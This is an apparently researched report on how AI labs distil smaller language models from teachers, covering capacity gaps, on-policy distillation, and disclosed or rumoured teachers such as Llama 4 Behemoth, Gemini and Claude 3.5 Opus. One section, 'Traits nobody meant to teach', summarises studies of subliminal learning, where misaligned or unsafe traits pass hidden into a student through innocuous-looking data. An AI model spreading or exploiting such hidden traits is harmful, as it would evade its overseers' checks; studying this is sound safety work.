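In the Apple experiments, improving the teacher helped the student only up to a point, after which further improvement made the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In the formula, a better teacher lowers the first term but raises the shortfall, and eventually the shortfall rises faster than the first term falls. Larger students benefited from better teachers before reaching that point. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on how well each model can learn, and that a difference in size is only one possible cause.

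The evidence is mixed on whether the capacity gap is general. If it were, a lab's largest model would often be the wrong teacher for its smallest product. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compares teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters and finds the effect on some tasks but not others. In *CompoDistill* (2025), which used models that handle both images and text, students did better with the stronger teacher each time. A student with 0.5 billion parameters improved substantially when its teacher was replaced by a larger one of 4 billion, and a student with 1.8 billion learned more from a 7-billion teacher than from a 4-billion one, though the 7-billion teacher also came from a newer generation. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) describes the gap as worst for small students and adds a stage that adapts the teacher to them before distillation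 starts. A lab that met the problem could try something similar.

A teacher's training can matter much more than its size. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter student two different teachers for mathematics. One was a 7-billion-parameter model made by the same recipe as the student, and the other was a copy of the student after further reinforcement learning. The 7-billion model had slightly better scores, but the student learned nothing from it. The student closed more than 80 percent of the gap between itself and the improved copy when that copy was its teacher. A 7-billion teacher that had also been through further reinforcement learning did help the student.

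Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher has to have learned something missing from the student's training, and that being a bigger version of the student isn't enough. It also helps if the two models reason in a similar style. When they don't, the lab can first train the student on the teacher's written answers. In these experiments, that gave better results even at the end of training.

According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the teachers in many of this year's published recipes are specialists of the same size as the student. Proof that a product had a teacher would therefore not show that the teacher was larger, which weakens one argument that labs keep larger models internal.

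### Skills, facts and long tasks

Students pick up ways of reasoning much more easily than facts. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated the two by inventing the facts. Each "fact" was a table that gave a random digit for every pair of digits, so a model could know the entries only by memorising them. The skill was to combine seven table lookups in the right order. Some problems branched, so the model had to return to an earlier result after working out another.

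At the start, the students had learned 20 tables and could follow a straight chain of steps, but they could solve almost no branching problems. One teacher was a copy of the student that had learned five more tables, and another was a copy that had learned to handle branches. After on-policy distillation, the students solved 79.1 percent of branching problems with a structure that had not appeared in training, compared with 0.7 percent for a control group. They correctly answered only 13.1 percent of single questions about the new tables, and 0.5 percent of chains in which every step needed a new table.

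Switching to forward KL restored much of the missing factual learning, as expected from the soup arithmetic. A student can't be rewarded for a right answer it never writes. Tang and Yang found the same pattern outside their artificial task, where on-policy distillation with reverse KL raised competition mathematics scores by 6.5 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

The effect of distillation depends on the student's earlier training as well as the choice of loss. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, trained students with 1 billion parameters using teachers with 1, 7 and 13 billion. A moderate amount of forward-KL distillation improved both reasoning and recall in students trained from scratch. In students that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation still improved reasoning, but they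 learned facts more slowly than they would have from the text alone.

This happened because the student had already learned most of the easy facts. It recalled 67 percent of the facts in the fifth where the 7-billion-parameter teacher was most certain, and 5 percent in the fifth where the teacher was least certain. For most of the facts the student had yet to learn, the teacher spread its probability over many wrong answers, while the text contained the right one. He and colleagues got better results by using the teacher only where it was confident. Their students kept about 97 percent of the factual recall that ordinary training gave, and scored 61 to 71 percent higher on reasoning.

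*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that students trained on long written-out solutions could learn reasoning habits, such as splitting a problem into parts, even from solutions that started from false facts. Some outsiders estimate a model's size from its factual recall, because small models are weak on obscure facts.

Few papers report scores for teacher and student on the same test. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) reports both for students with under 1 billion parameters that learned to summarise and label articles. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports both for logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The table lists these scores beside those from Tang and Yang, whose student scores are averages over four models and whose teacher scores come from one of those four.

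| Task | Source | Parameters, teacher → student | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of summaries | *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* | 8 billion → under 1 billion | 88.6 | 75.1 |
| Faithfulness to the article | *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* | 8 billion → under 1 billion | 96 | 77.8 |
| Logic puzzles | *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* | 8 billion → 0.6 billion | 64.5 | below 64.5 with the usual method, above it with a variant |
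| Branching problems of a new shape | Tang and Yang | same size | 100 | 79.1 |
| New facts | Tang and Yang | same size | 100 | 13.1 |

On the logic puzzles, a student with less than a tenth of the parameters outperformed its teacher. That is about the best result a lab could hope for, but it came on one narrow task that the student had trained on directly. On the new facts, by contrast, the student did badly even though it was as large as its teacher.

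Long tasks are hard to teach on-policy. Li and colleagues had the teacher finish solutions the student had started. The teacher's help raised accuracy by 37 percentage points when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 after 16,000, because by then the student's text was so unlike the teacher's own. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at limits of 10,000 or 15,000. An agent working on a large codebase can easily write more than that, so Li and colleagues doubt that the method will extend to such work without changes.

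Performance in unfamiliar domains is harder to judge. The students in Tang and Yang's experiment did almost as well on new problem structures as on those the teacher had practised, but the underlying facts were all familiar. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested teachers trained to ignore misleading clues, which point to the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Their students often relied on these clues more than the teachers did, and the teachers' training carried over best between models of similar size. Such a student can do well on a familiar test and then fail on a customer's unusual data.

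Ordinary benchmarks would miss much of this. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) lists other losses that an average score can hide. For example, the student may be worse at judging when not to answer, handle fewer rare cases well, and be less able to recover from its own errors. A student that scores within two or three points of its teacher may therefore be further behind in practice.

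### Traits nobody meant to teach

A student can also pick up traits from training data that has no visible connection to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and train a student on the rest. The student then names cats far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that harmful behaviour could spread in the same way.

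Their explanation depends on teacher and student having started from the same parameters, as *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) points out. In two such models, the same parameters have the same function, so a change that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to make its preferences more like the teacher's. There is no reason to expect this in models that started from different parameters.

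A small student can't have the same starting parameters as a much larger teacher, unless the lab made the student by cutting the teacher down. A large internal model should therefore pass on fewer hidden traits than a specialist the same size as the student would. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, confirm that hidden traits transfer much more weakly between different models.

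Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* that more data made a teacher's hidden traits stronger in its student. They told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every such name from the data it wrote. After 100,000 examples, a student from Google's Gemma family ranked GPT first among its possible identities. Trends were similar when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model taught a 3-billion one. In another test, the teacher and student shared the same base model, and the teacher was told to be evil but wrote only numbers. Human judges rated 38 percent of the student's answers unsafe after 40,000 examples, compared with 3.3 percent for a control.

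Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and it vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the instructions matched those in its training, and in 13 percent when there were no instructions. Dong and colleagues found the effect when training the whole model, but they used ordinary written answers instead of numbers, a setup closer to what labs do.

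When a large teacher has a different base from its student, the more likely route is through the visible content of the teacher's answers. A student trained on those answers will copy that content, including mistakes, whether or not the two models share parameters.

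## Teachers that developers have disclosed

A few developers have named or described the model that taught one of their products. Developers know how they trained their own models, so their statements are better evidence than anything outsiders can infer from a student model's behaviour. But most of these statements support only part of the usual story, in which a lab builds a larger model mainly to teach the public one and withholds it because of its running costs. The table shows how well the main cases support each of the four claims in that story.

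| Teacher or possible teacher | Larger than the public model? | Taught it? | Built mainly to teach? | Withheld because of serving cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not; reports blame quality |
| Google's internal models | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro candidates | Probably | Unknown | No | Probably not; reports blame quality |
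| DeepSeek-R1 and the large Qwen3 models | Yes | Yes | No | Not withheld |
| The specialists behind DeepSeek-V4 and similar models | No | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |

### Llama 4 Behemoth

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. It also described a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. The sizes below come from Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025).

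| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Released in April 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | Yes |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | Yes |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | No |

Meta called Behemoth a "teacher model" and said two smaller models, Maverick and Scout, were its best yet "thanks to distillation from Llama 4 Behemoth". That establishes the first two claims for Maverick. The evidence for Scout is a little weaker, because Meta describes the training method only for Maverick.

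The method was codistillation, in which the student learns from a teacher that is still in training. The teacher already predicts each next token as part of its own pretraining, and the student can use those predictions as its targets. If both models train on the same text, producing the targets takes almost no extra compute.

Codistillation saved Meta a lot of computation because Behemoth is so much larger than Maverick. Training Maverick on one token takes about 102 billion operations, at six for each active parameter. Having a finished Behemoth score the same token would take another 576 billion, at two for each, which is more than five times as many as the training itself. Scoring 30 trillion tokens, roughly the amount of training data Meta reports, would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Codistillation made this separate scoring unnecessary for most of the student's text, and Meta ran Behemoth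 separately only on data that it added for the student.

One drawback is that a half-trained teacher makes worse predictions than a finished one. Meta says its loss function "dynamically weights the soft and hard targets through training", so λ, the teacher's weight in the mixed-loss formula, changed during training. Meta didn't publish the schedule, but a sensible one would put most of the weight on the text while Behemoth was weak and shift it towards Behemoth's probabilities later.

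Meta probably built Behemoth for more than teaching. Pretraining it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with 0.3 × 10²⁵ for Maverick. At the speed Meta reports, 390 trillion operations a second on each of 32,000 chips, Behemoth would need about seven weeks and Maverick less than three days. The Apple experiments suggest that a lab with two such small students, and no other use for the teacher, would do better to put the compute into training the students.

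Meta also put a lot of work into making Behemoth a good assistant, which is unnecessary for a model that only supplies next-token probabilities during pretraining. It threw out 95 percent of Behemoth's example answers to concentrate on the most useful ones, compared with 50 percent for the smaller models, and rebuilt its reinforcement learning software to handle two trillion parameters. Meta wrote that it was "not yet releasing" Behemoth because training hadn't finished, which implies that it intended to release the model.

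Meta first planned to release Behemoth at its developer conference in April, then in June, and then in "fall or later", according to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from May 2025. Engineers were reportedly struggling to improve the model significantly, and people inside the company questioned whether it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release.

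There is less evidence about how the project ended. *llama 4*, a page of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, records that Meta aborted Behemoth before release because of poor performance. By September 2026, Meta had moved on to another family of models, Muse, and a new Muse model overtook all of Google's on a closely watched index that month, according to Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*.

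According to these accounts, Meta did not release Behemoth because of its quality, not its cost. Behemoth would certainly have been expensive to serve. It needs 17 times as much arithmetic per token as Maverick. At 8 bits per parameter, and with half the memory kept free for conversations, it would occupy seven H100 servers, whereas Meta says Maverick runs on one. But Meta gives its Llama models away, and whoever downloads one pays to run it. Moonshot AI published the parameters of the even larger Kimi K3 in 2026, and Meta could have done the same with Behemoth without serving any users. The cost of serving is therefore a weaker explanation for Meta than for a company that sells access to its models.

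Cost may still have influenced the decision indirectly, because a model that costs more to run has to offer a bigger improvement to justify a release. Few people would set up seven servers for a slight improvement that would have been welcome in a model the size of Maverick. Meta had said that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, but it claimed the state of the art only among models that don't reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1, which does reason at length, had been free to download since January.

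Meta used Behemoth, a very large model, as a teacher but never released it, most likely because it disappointed the people who made it.

### Google's unnamed teachers

Google says openly that it distils its small models, but says much less about which models it distils them from. Its paper *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that models of "Flash size and below" use distillation, as they did in the Gemini 1.5 generation. Flash is Google's name for its smaller, faster models.

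The team also describes a practical problem with storage. It saves the teacher's predictions for the student to learn from, and a full set contains one probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the predictions for 15 trillion tokens of text would fill 7.5 million terabytes.

Google instead keeps an approximation with only k probabilities at each position. In the soup example, with k = 2, it might keep "hot" and "salty" and drop "purple". If k were 50 and each entry took five bytes to store the token and its probability, the same 15 trillion tokens would need 3,750 terabytes. That is still far more than the text itself, but the team considers it worthwhile because distillation improves the small models so much.

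A lab can get detailed probabilities for trillions of tokens only from a model that it runs itself, so Google almost certainly taught Flash with one of its own models. The team doesn't name the teacher in the passage about distillation, but elsewhere calls Gemini 2.5 Pro "our most capable model yet". Taken literally, that would rule out a better unreleased model, but companies often use such phrases to compare only the products they have released.

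Google has also disclosed using a teacher for its open Gemma 3 models. In a report quoted by Hugging Face, Google credits "an improved version of knowledge distillation from a large IT teacher", where IT stands for instruction-tuned. That teacher could equally be a Gemini model that Google sells or one it keeps internal. Hugging Face infers from a similar recipe that Gemma 4 also learned from a teacher.

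The closest Google has come to confirming a hidden teacher was in February 2026, when Jeff Dean said in a reply about Ultra that some internal models aren't necessarily meant for release. His reply doesn't show that any of them is larger than Pro, since they could be experiments, reward models or specialists in one subject.

In the same interview, Dean told Latent Space that a lab needs a frontier model before it can distil it into a smaller one. He had just described the frontier model as the high-end one that people use for deep reasoning and complicated mathematics, which sounds like Pro. If so, the teacher he had in mind was a product, and he was explaining why Google makes both Pro and Flash.

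He also gave a reason for distilling that is unrelated to secrecy, saying that a teacher's probabilities let a small model benefit from many passes over the same training data. This fits the Apple finding that a teacher is most useful when good text is limited.

Four of Gemini's leaders, including Dean, discussed distillation again in May 2026. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* mixes up the speakers in places, so their remarks are best attributed to the group. They said that Google uses "just one excellent teacher and one student", and that the recipe is close to the one in the 2015 paper, with fewer temperature tricks. One of them described Google's habit of "packing the intelligence of the Pro model back into Flash", which is the clearest sign that Pro is the usual teacher.

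One of the group also said that current models "aren't actually that much bigger" than those of three or four years earlier. He was talking about how much more ability a model of a given size can hold, and may have meant only the models Google serves. If he was including internal models, Google had no giant teacher in May 2026.

### Four Flash models and no Pro

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told the public to expect a larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June, but Google released one Flash model after another instead. The dates below for Pro and Flash models come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the documents that accompany its models.

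| Date (2026) | Model |
|---|---|
| February 19 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| May 19 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| July 21 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| August 13 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| September 2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| November 12 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon |

In July, Google confirmed to Bloomberg that it was testing the larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, as Android Authority reported. Matt Southern of Search Engine Journal noted that Google had described tests with partners, not a public release, and that it hadn't set a new date. When Gemini 3.7 Flash came out in August, Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) still described 3.5 Pro as promised but not delivered.

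Bloomberg reported that the delay was due particularly to problems with the model's coding, and that Google had changed the training data in late June to improve it, with disappointing results. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had discarded several internal candidates because they didn't improve enough on Flash. Google disputed only the suggestion that it was slow, saying it was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" and keeping them cost-effective.

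Computing power was also a factor, mainly in development. People who spoke to the Journal said that Flash models take less computing to modify than Pro models, so several teams can try different ideas at once. Android Authority mentions that Google employees were competing for computing power. Customers were using more of it too. According to Shao, developers' traffic through Google's API had grown from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute in a quarter, and Google said its supply of computing was still limited. None of this shows that Google had a finished Pro model that was good enough to sell but too expensive to serve.

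A new Pro model also had to be better than Flash, which was already strong. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74 percent of runs on DeepSWE, which tests whether a coding agent can turn a short request into a working change to existing software. Flash cost an average of $2.36 per task and Opus $11.84. Customers with that sort of work would have had little reason to pay more for a Pro model that was only slightly better. But Flash ranked only tenth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used comparison of models, so other companies had clearly built better models.

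It is also unclear which model taught Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newest Pro model on sale at the time was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was three months old. Google could have used that, an early version of 3.5 Pro, or one of the internal models Dean mentioned. An early 3.5 Pro would help explain the Journal's report. Dean said that distillation can bring a small model "very close to your largest model performance", which would make the teacher look like a poor improvement on its student. This is speculation, but a lab could end up with an unreleased teacher this way without having planned to.

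The improvement in the later Flash models can be explained without a better teacher. Google attributed part of the progress in Gemini 3.8 Flash to long-running loops in which AI agents "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models", and Shao describes months of investment in coding and reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement also came from the model doing more work on each task. Artificial Analysis found that 3.8 Flash cost about 40 percent more per task than 3.7 Flash at the same price per token, because it wrote 30 percent more output and took more turns.

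By December 2026, Google was again selling a flagship model, under a different name. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on September 30 that the new model would be "rolling out soon". Google released it on October 13, after "months of delays and a leadership shakeup" at Google DeepMind, according to Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

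The price of Gemini 4 Argon doesn't suggest that Google has barely enough computing to run it. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) lists an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, rising to $4 and $20 after November 30. The full price matches Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5 and is a little over five times the introductory price of Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Google had been too short of computing to offer a flagship in the summer, it would be odd to sell one at half price in the autumn. However, Argon may need less computing than the abandoned candidates would have.

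When Argon went on sale, Google said that its Chrome browser team had used it to finish months of work on the browser's code in weeks. Google's staff must therefore have had Argon at least a few weeks before the public did, which is a normal delay before a release.

The cheaper models followed within about five weeks, according to Kavukcuoglu's posts *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (all 2026). Google presents Hydrogen as fast and cost-efficient, and Neon as offering "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost. If Argon was their teacher, it went on sale before they did. The order of release is only weak evidence that it was, since a lab can finish a model months before selling it.

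Gemini 3.5 Pro seems never to have gone on general sale. Google DeepMind's index had no entry for it in late November, but the index was clearly incomplete, since it also left out Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Similarly, Google had earlier released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only", according to a footnote in the index, while 2.0 Flash became a regular product. It isn't clear whether Google used any of the discarded 3.5 Pro candidates to teach another model or as the starting point for Argon.

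### Teachers that anyone can use

Some developers have published the teacher along with its students. DeepSeek had R1 write out its reasoning on many problems and used the text to train much smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. It also released R1, so anyone can compare the teacher with its students. Alibaba used its large Qwen3 models to teach the small ones by scoring what the small ones wrote, and it published both.

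These teachers were also products. People used R1 for its reasoning, which justified the cost of building it even without distillation. The Apple experiments found distillation most worthwhile in such cases.

Disclosures are likely to leave out the teachers that outsiders are most curious about, so the disclosed cases don't show that most teachers are public. A developer reveals no secrets by naming a teacher that anyone can download, but naming a hidden one tells competitors about its plans and invites customers to ask why they can't have the better model. Meta named Behemoth when it expected to release the model.

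### Teachers no larger than their students

In 2026 many developers used distillation for a different purpose, to try to prevent the damage that reinforcement learning on one skill tends to do to others. For example, a model that has learned mathematics may get worse at it when trained on coding. The teachers in these cases were usually no bigger than their students.

Some developers copy a model and train each copy as a specialist in a single field. DeepSeek-V4 is the clearest example in Hugging Face's survey of the year's technical reports. Each specialist first learns from example answers in its field and then goes through reinforcement learning. A single student model then learns from all the specialists by on-policy distillation and gains most of their skills. The table shows how five developers chose their teachers, according to the same survey.

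| Model | Developer | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | A specialist for each field |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | Several specialists |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | More than ten specialists |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | An earlier saved version of the model |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | The same model with a hint in its prompt |

GLM-5's developers trained it in successive rounds of reinforcement learning, then used an earlier version as a teacher to restore abilities that had weakened along the way. Cursor used no separate teacher. Its researchers added a hint about the behaviour they wanted to the model's prompt, then trained the model to give the same probabilities without the hint. A company could truthfully call any of these models "distilled" without having a larger one.

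The specialists fit part of the usual story, since a lab trains them mainly to teach and customers never see them. The lab has little reason to sell ten models that each do one thing when it can sell one model that does nearly all of them. But the specialists aren't especially large, and they cost about as much per token to run as the model on sale.

These recipes describe how the labs combined skills towards the end of training, so they don't rule out a larger teacher earlier on, for example to write synthetic data. The developers that publish such recipes also tend to release their largest models. No larger model is on sale to teach these flagships, so specialists of the same size are an obvious choice. A company making a small, cheap product has more reason to use a large teacher.

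Google seems to be doing the latter. In the February interview, one of Dean's hosts asked about this newer use, in which a lab distils skills from reinforcement learning back into one model without losing other skills. Dean answered by describing how a small model learns from "the much larger model". When Google reports that it distilled a Flash model, it probably means that the teacher was bigger, though it hasn't said how much bigger or whether customers could use that teacher.

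## Reports from unnamed sources: the case of Claude 3.5 Opus

The best-known report of a lab keeping a large model private and using it to train a smaller one concerns Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic announced in 2024 and never released. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) at the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Scaling Laws* on December 11 that Anthropic had finished training Opus and that it "performed well". They wrote that instead of selling it, Anthropic used it to generate synthetic data and act as a reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its medium-sized model. By their account, Anthropic also used data from its customers, and the result was the "new" Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024.

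Patel and colleagues attribute the decision to cost. The new Sonnet was much better than the old one and cost about the same to run, so they saw no economic sense in selling an expensive Opus as well. They make three of the four usual claims, omitting the claim that Anthropic built Opus to be a teacher. That claim seems unlikely, since Anthropic had promised to sell Opus.

### What the report is based on

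Patel and colleagues give no source for any of this, not even an anonymous one such as "people familiar with the matter". They may well have had one. In the same article they write that Anthropic "has line of sight" to a score of 80 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the best model at the time scored 2 percent. That sounds like something they heard from a person at Anthropic. But readers can't tell whether Patel and colleagues heard about Opus from someone who had worked on it or from someone repeating office gossip, or inferred the information themselves by reasoning about costs.

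The firm's article was also a long rebuttal to journalists' reports that larger training runs no longer produced much better models. A successful 3.5 Opus supported that rebuttal, which is a reason to want a second source for the claim that the model performed well.

Outsiders could check only one piece of evidence, which was that Sonnet had improved at a similar running cost. That was already public, and better training data or methods could have produced the improvement without Opus. The improvement was also modest overall. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* gives the October version 133 points on an overall index of ability and the June version 130, on a scale where the best model now has 173. The gain was larger on some tests, such as the reasoning test SimpleBench, where the score rose from 28 to 41 percent.

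### What Anthropic and the press said in 2024

Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and promised that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and Claude 3.5 Opus would follow later that year. On October 8, a page on its website still listed Opus as coming "Later this year". On October 22, the day the new Sonnet came out, Willison (2024), in *Wayback Machine*, compared an archived copy of that page with the live one and found that Opus was no longer listed.

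A spokesperson later called this a marketing decision to show only "available and benchmarked models", according to the Bloomberg story that Willison (2024) quotes. That only partly fits the facts, because on October 22 the page still listed 3.5 Haiku as coming later in the year. Anthropic had published test results for Haiku by early November, so perhaps the difference was that it had results it was willing to show for Haiku but not for Opus.

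In an interview published on November 11, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave no release date for Opus but said that the company still planned, "as far as we know", to release it, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Asked why it was taking so long, he described the usual steps: months of pretraining, then post-training that "often takes effort to get it right", then safety tests and work to make a model run efficiently. He didn't say which of these was delaying Opus.

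He also said the new Sonnet was better at programming because Anthropic had improved pretraining, post-training and evaluation all at once. Later he said that a lab can quickly make a better pretrained model of the same size as an old one. Neither remark rules out a larger teacher, but together they describe how ordinary improvements could produce the same result without one.

Bloomberg's story came out two days later, and NDTV republished it in full. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Anthropic was having trouble developing 3.5 Opus. One of them said that Anthropic had trained the model and found it better than the older version, but not by as much as it should have been, given its size and what it cost to build and run. The "older version" was presumably Claude 3 Opus, which was a low standard by then, since Amodei had said in the interview that even the June Sonnet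 was smarter.

Bloomberg's source and SemiAnalysis agree that Anthropic trained 3.5 Opus and that its cost counted against it. They disagree about its quality, and only SemiAnalysis claims that it was used to train Sonnet. Other press accounts add less evidence than they seem to. Chang and Ke of DIGITIMES Asia report that 3.5 Opus missed internal benchmarks, but they were summarising stories by Bloomberg, The Information and Reuters, so their report isn't independent confirmation.

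### What Amodei denied

On January 29, 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap models had alarmed investors, Amodei published the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". Contradicting what he called "some rumors", he added that it "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model".

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* treated Amodei's statement as a denial that Opus had produced data for Sonnet. But Anthropic had sold two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the SemiAnalysis report was about the second. Amodei didn't specify which one he meant.

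Amodei's dates suggest that he meant the June model. He wrote that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months before the essay, or between late January and late April 2024, which fits a June release. He also wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, which appeared in March 2023. That gives June 2024, while the October model came out 19 months after GPT-4. If he meant only the June model, his statement and the SemiAnalysis report can both be true.

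The denial was about the June model rather than the one in the rumour, but there had been speculation about the June model too. In a December 2024 essay on shrinking models, Erdil had guessed that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from something larger.

There are also good reasons to think Amodei meant both versions. "In any way" is a sweeping phrase, and the most prominent rumour was about Opus and the October model. He wrote in the present tense that Sonnet "remains notably ahead" of DeepSeek's model, when the newest Sonnet was the October one. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a commentary posted on Hugging Face the next day, objects that the Sonnet he praised for coding was really the later version. Amodei may have thought of the October model as an update of the June one, and given the date of the original training run. If so, he was also denying that a larger model had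 any part in the update.

He knew the shared name caused confusion. In the November interview, he had agreed that the new Sonnet should have had a better name and called it "clunky to refer to".

The narrower reading is slightly more likely because the dates are the most specific part of the passage, but the wording is ambiguous. Amodei was in a position to know, and many of his own staff would have recognized a false statement. He also had a reason not to mention a larger teacher if there was one, because he was arguing that Sonnet had been fairly cheap to make, and the teacher's cost would have weakened that argument. His statement is strong evidence that the June model had no larger teacher and weaker evidence about the October model.

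Amodei also wrote in the essay that AI companies use their spare chips partly to train "larger models that are not yet ready", or ones that needed more than one attempt. He didn't name any, but the description fits Bloomberg's account of 3.5 Opus better than SemiAnalysis's.

### A hidden GPT-5

In January 2025, shortly before the denial, the writer Alberto Romero published *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* in The Algorithmic Bridge. He used the Opus story to suggest that OpenAI had also already built a large model, GPT-5, and was keeping it to train other models. He called this "pure speculation" and said that no leak supported it.

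Romero combines the two accounts of Opus into one, in which the model was better than its predecessors but not worth its running costs, so Anthropic used it as a teacher. He argues that OpenAI was under the same pressures, with disappointing training runs of its own and some 300 million people using ChatGPT every week. GPT-4o was better than GPT-4 although, by Erdil's estimate, it was much smaller. Romero rules out longer training as the explanation because he thinks the labs had run out of good text. He infers that GPT-4o was distilled from a teacher, which he supposes was GPT-5.

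He added a motive specific to OpenAI. Its agreement with Microsoft excluded any system that OpenAI's board declared to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Keeping GPT-5 internal would let OpenAI put off deciding whether it was AGI.

The weakest step is concluding that if GPT-4o had a teacher, the teacher was hidden. If GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4, its teacher could have been GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. The timing also makes it hard to argue that the teacher was OpenAI's large new model, known internally as Orion. According to Bloomberg, Orion finished its first round of training in September 2024, four months after GPT-4o came out. One of Romero's readers also objected that Anthropic could simply have sold 3.5 Opus at a higher price and made a profit.

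### Using the best model to make data

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made a related argument about o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. In a comment that Willison (2025) quoted on January 16, Gwern said that a lab builds such a model in large part "to generate training data for the next model" rather than to sell it.

If o1 attempts a hard problem a thousand times and solves it once, the lab can take the successful attempt, cut out the dead ends, and train the next model on what remains. The next model then finds such answers with less searching, so it can attempt harder problems, and its successes become new training data. At any point the lab can distil the latest model into a cheap one for customers. Chips used to answer customers' questions aren't available to generate training data, so Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had bothered to sell o1-pro,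 the most expensive version. He thought that outsiders might never see some of the intermediate models, and gave Anthropic's unreleased Opus as an apparent example.

The lab needs a reliable way to recognise the one good attempt. This is easy for a program that has to pass tests or a mathematics problem with a known answer, but much harder for a book summary or a legal argument. The method also uses a lot of computing power, because the lab discards most of the attempts.

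But a lab can do both if it charges customers enough to keep some chips free. Gwern's argument is therefore a good reason to expect labs to use their best models heavily themselves, but a weaker reason to expect them not to sell comparable models.

### What happened next

The table compares what the two writers expected with what OpenAI has done since.

| Expected in January 2025 | Whose view | What happened |
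|---|---|---|
| OpenAI might never release GPT-5 | Romero | OpenAI released it to all ChatGPT users on August 7, 2025 |
| Labs might stop selling new base models (models before reasoning training) | Romero | OpenAI sold one, GPT-4.5, from February 27, 2025 |
| A larger hidden model was teaching OpenAI's products | Romero | The Information reported a larger teacher for o3; OpenAI hasn't confirmed it |
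| Outsiders might never see some of the best reasoning models | Gwern | OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and o3-pro on June 10 |
| Reasoning models would write training data for their successors | Gwern | OpenAI used synthetic data for GPT-5, but the model that wrote it is unknown |

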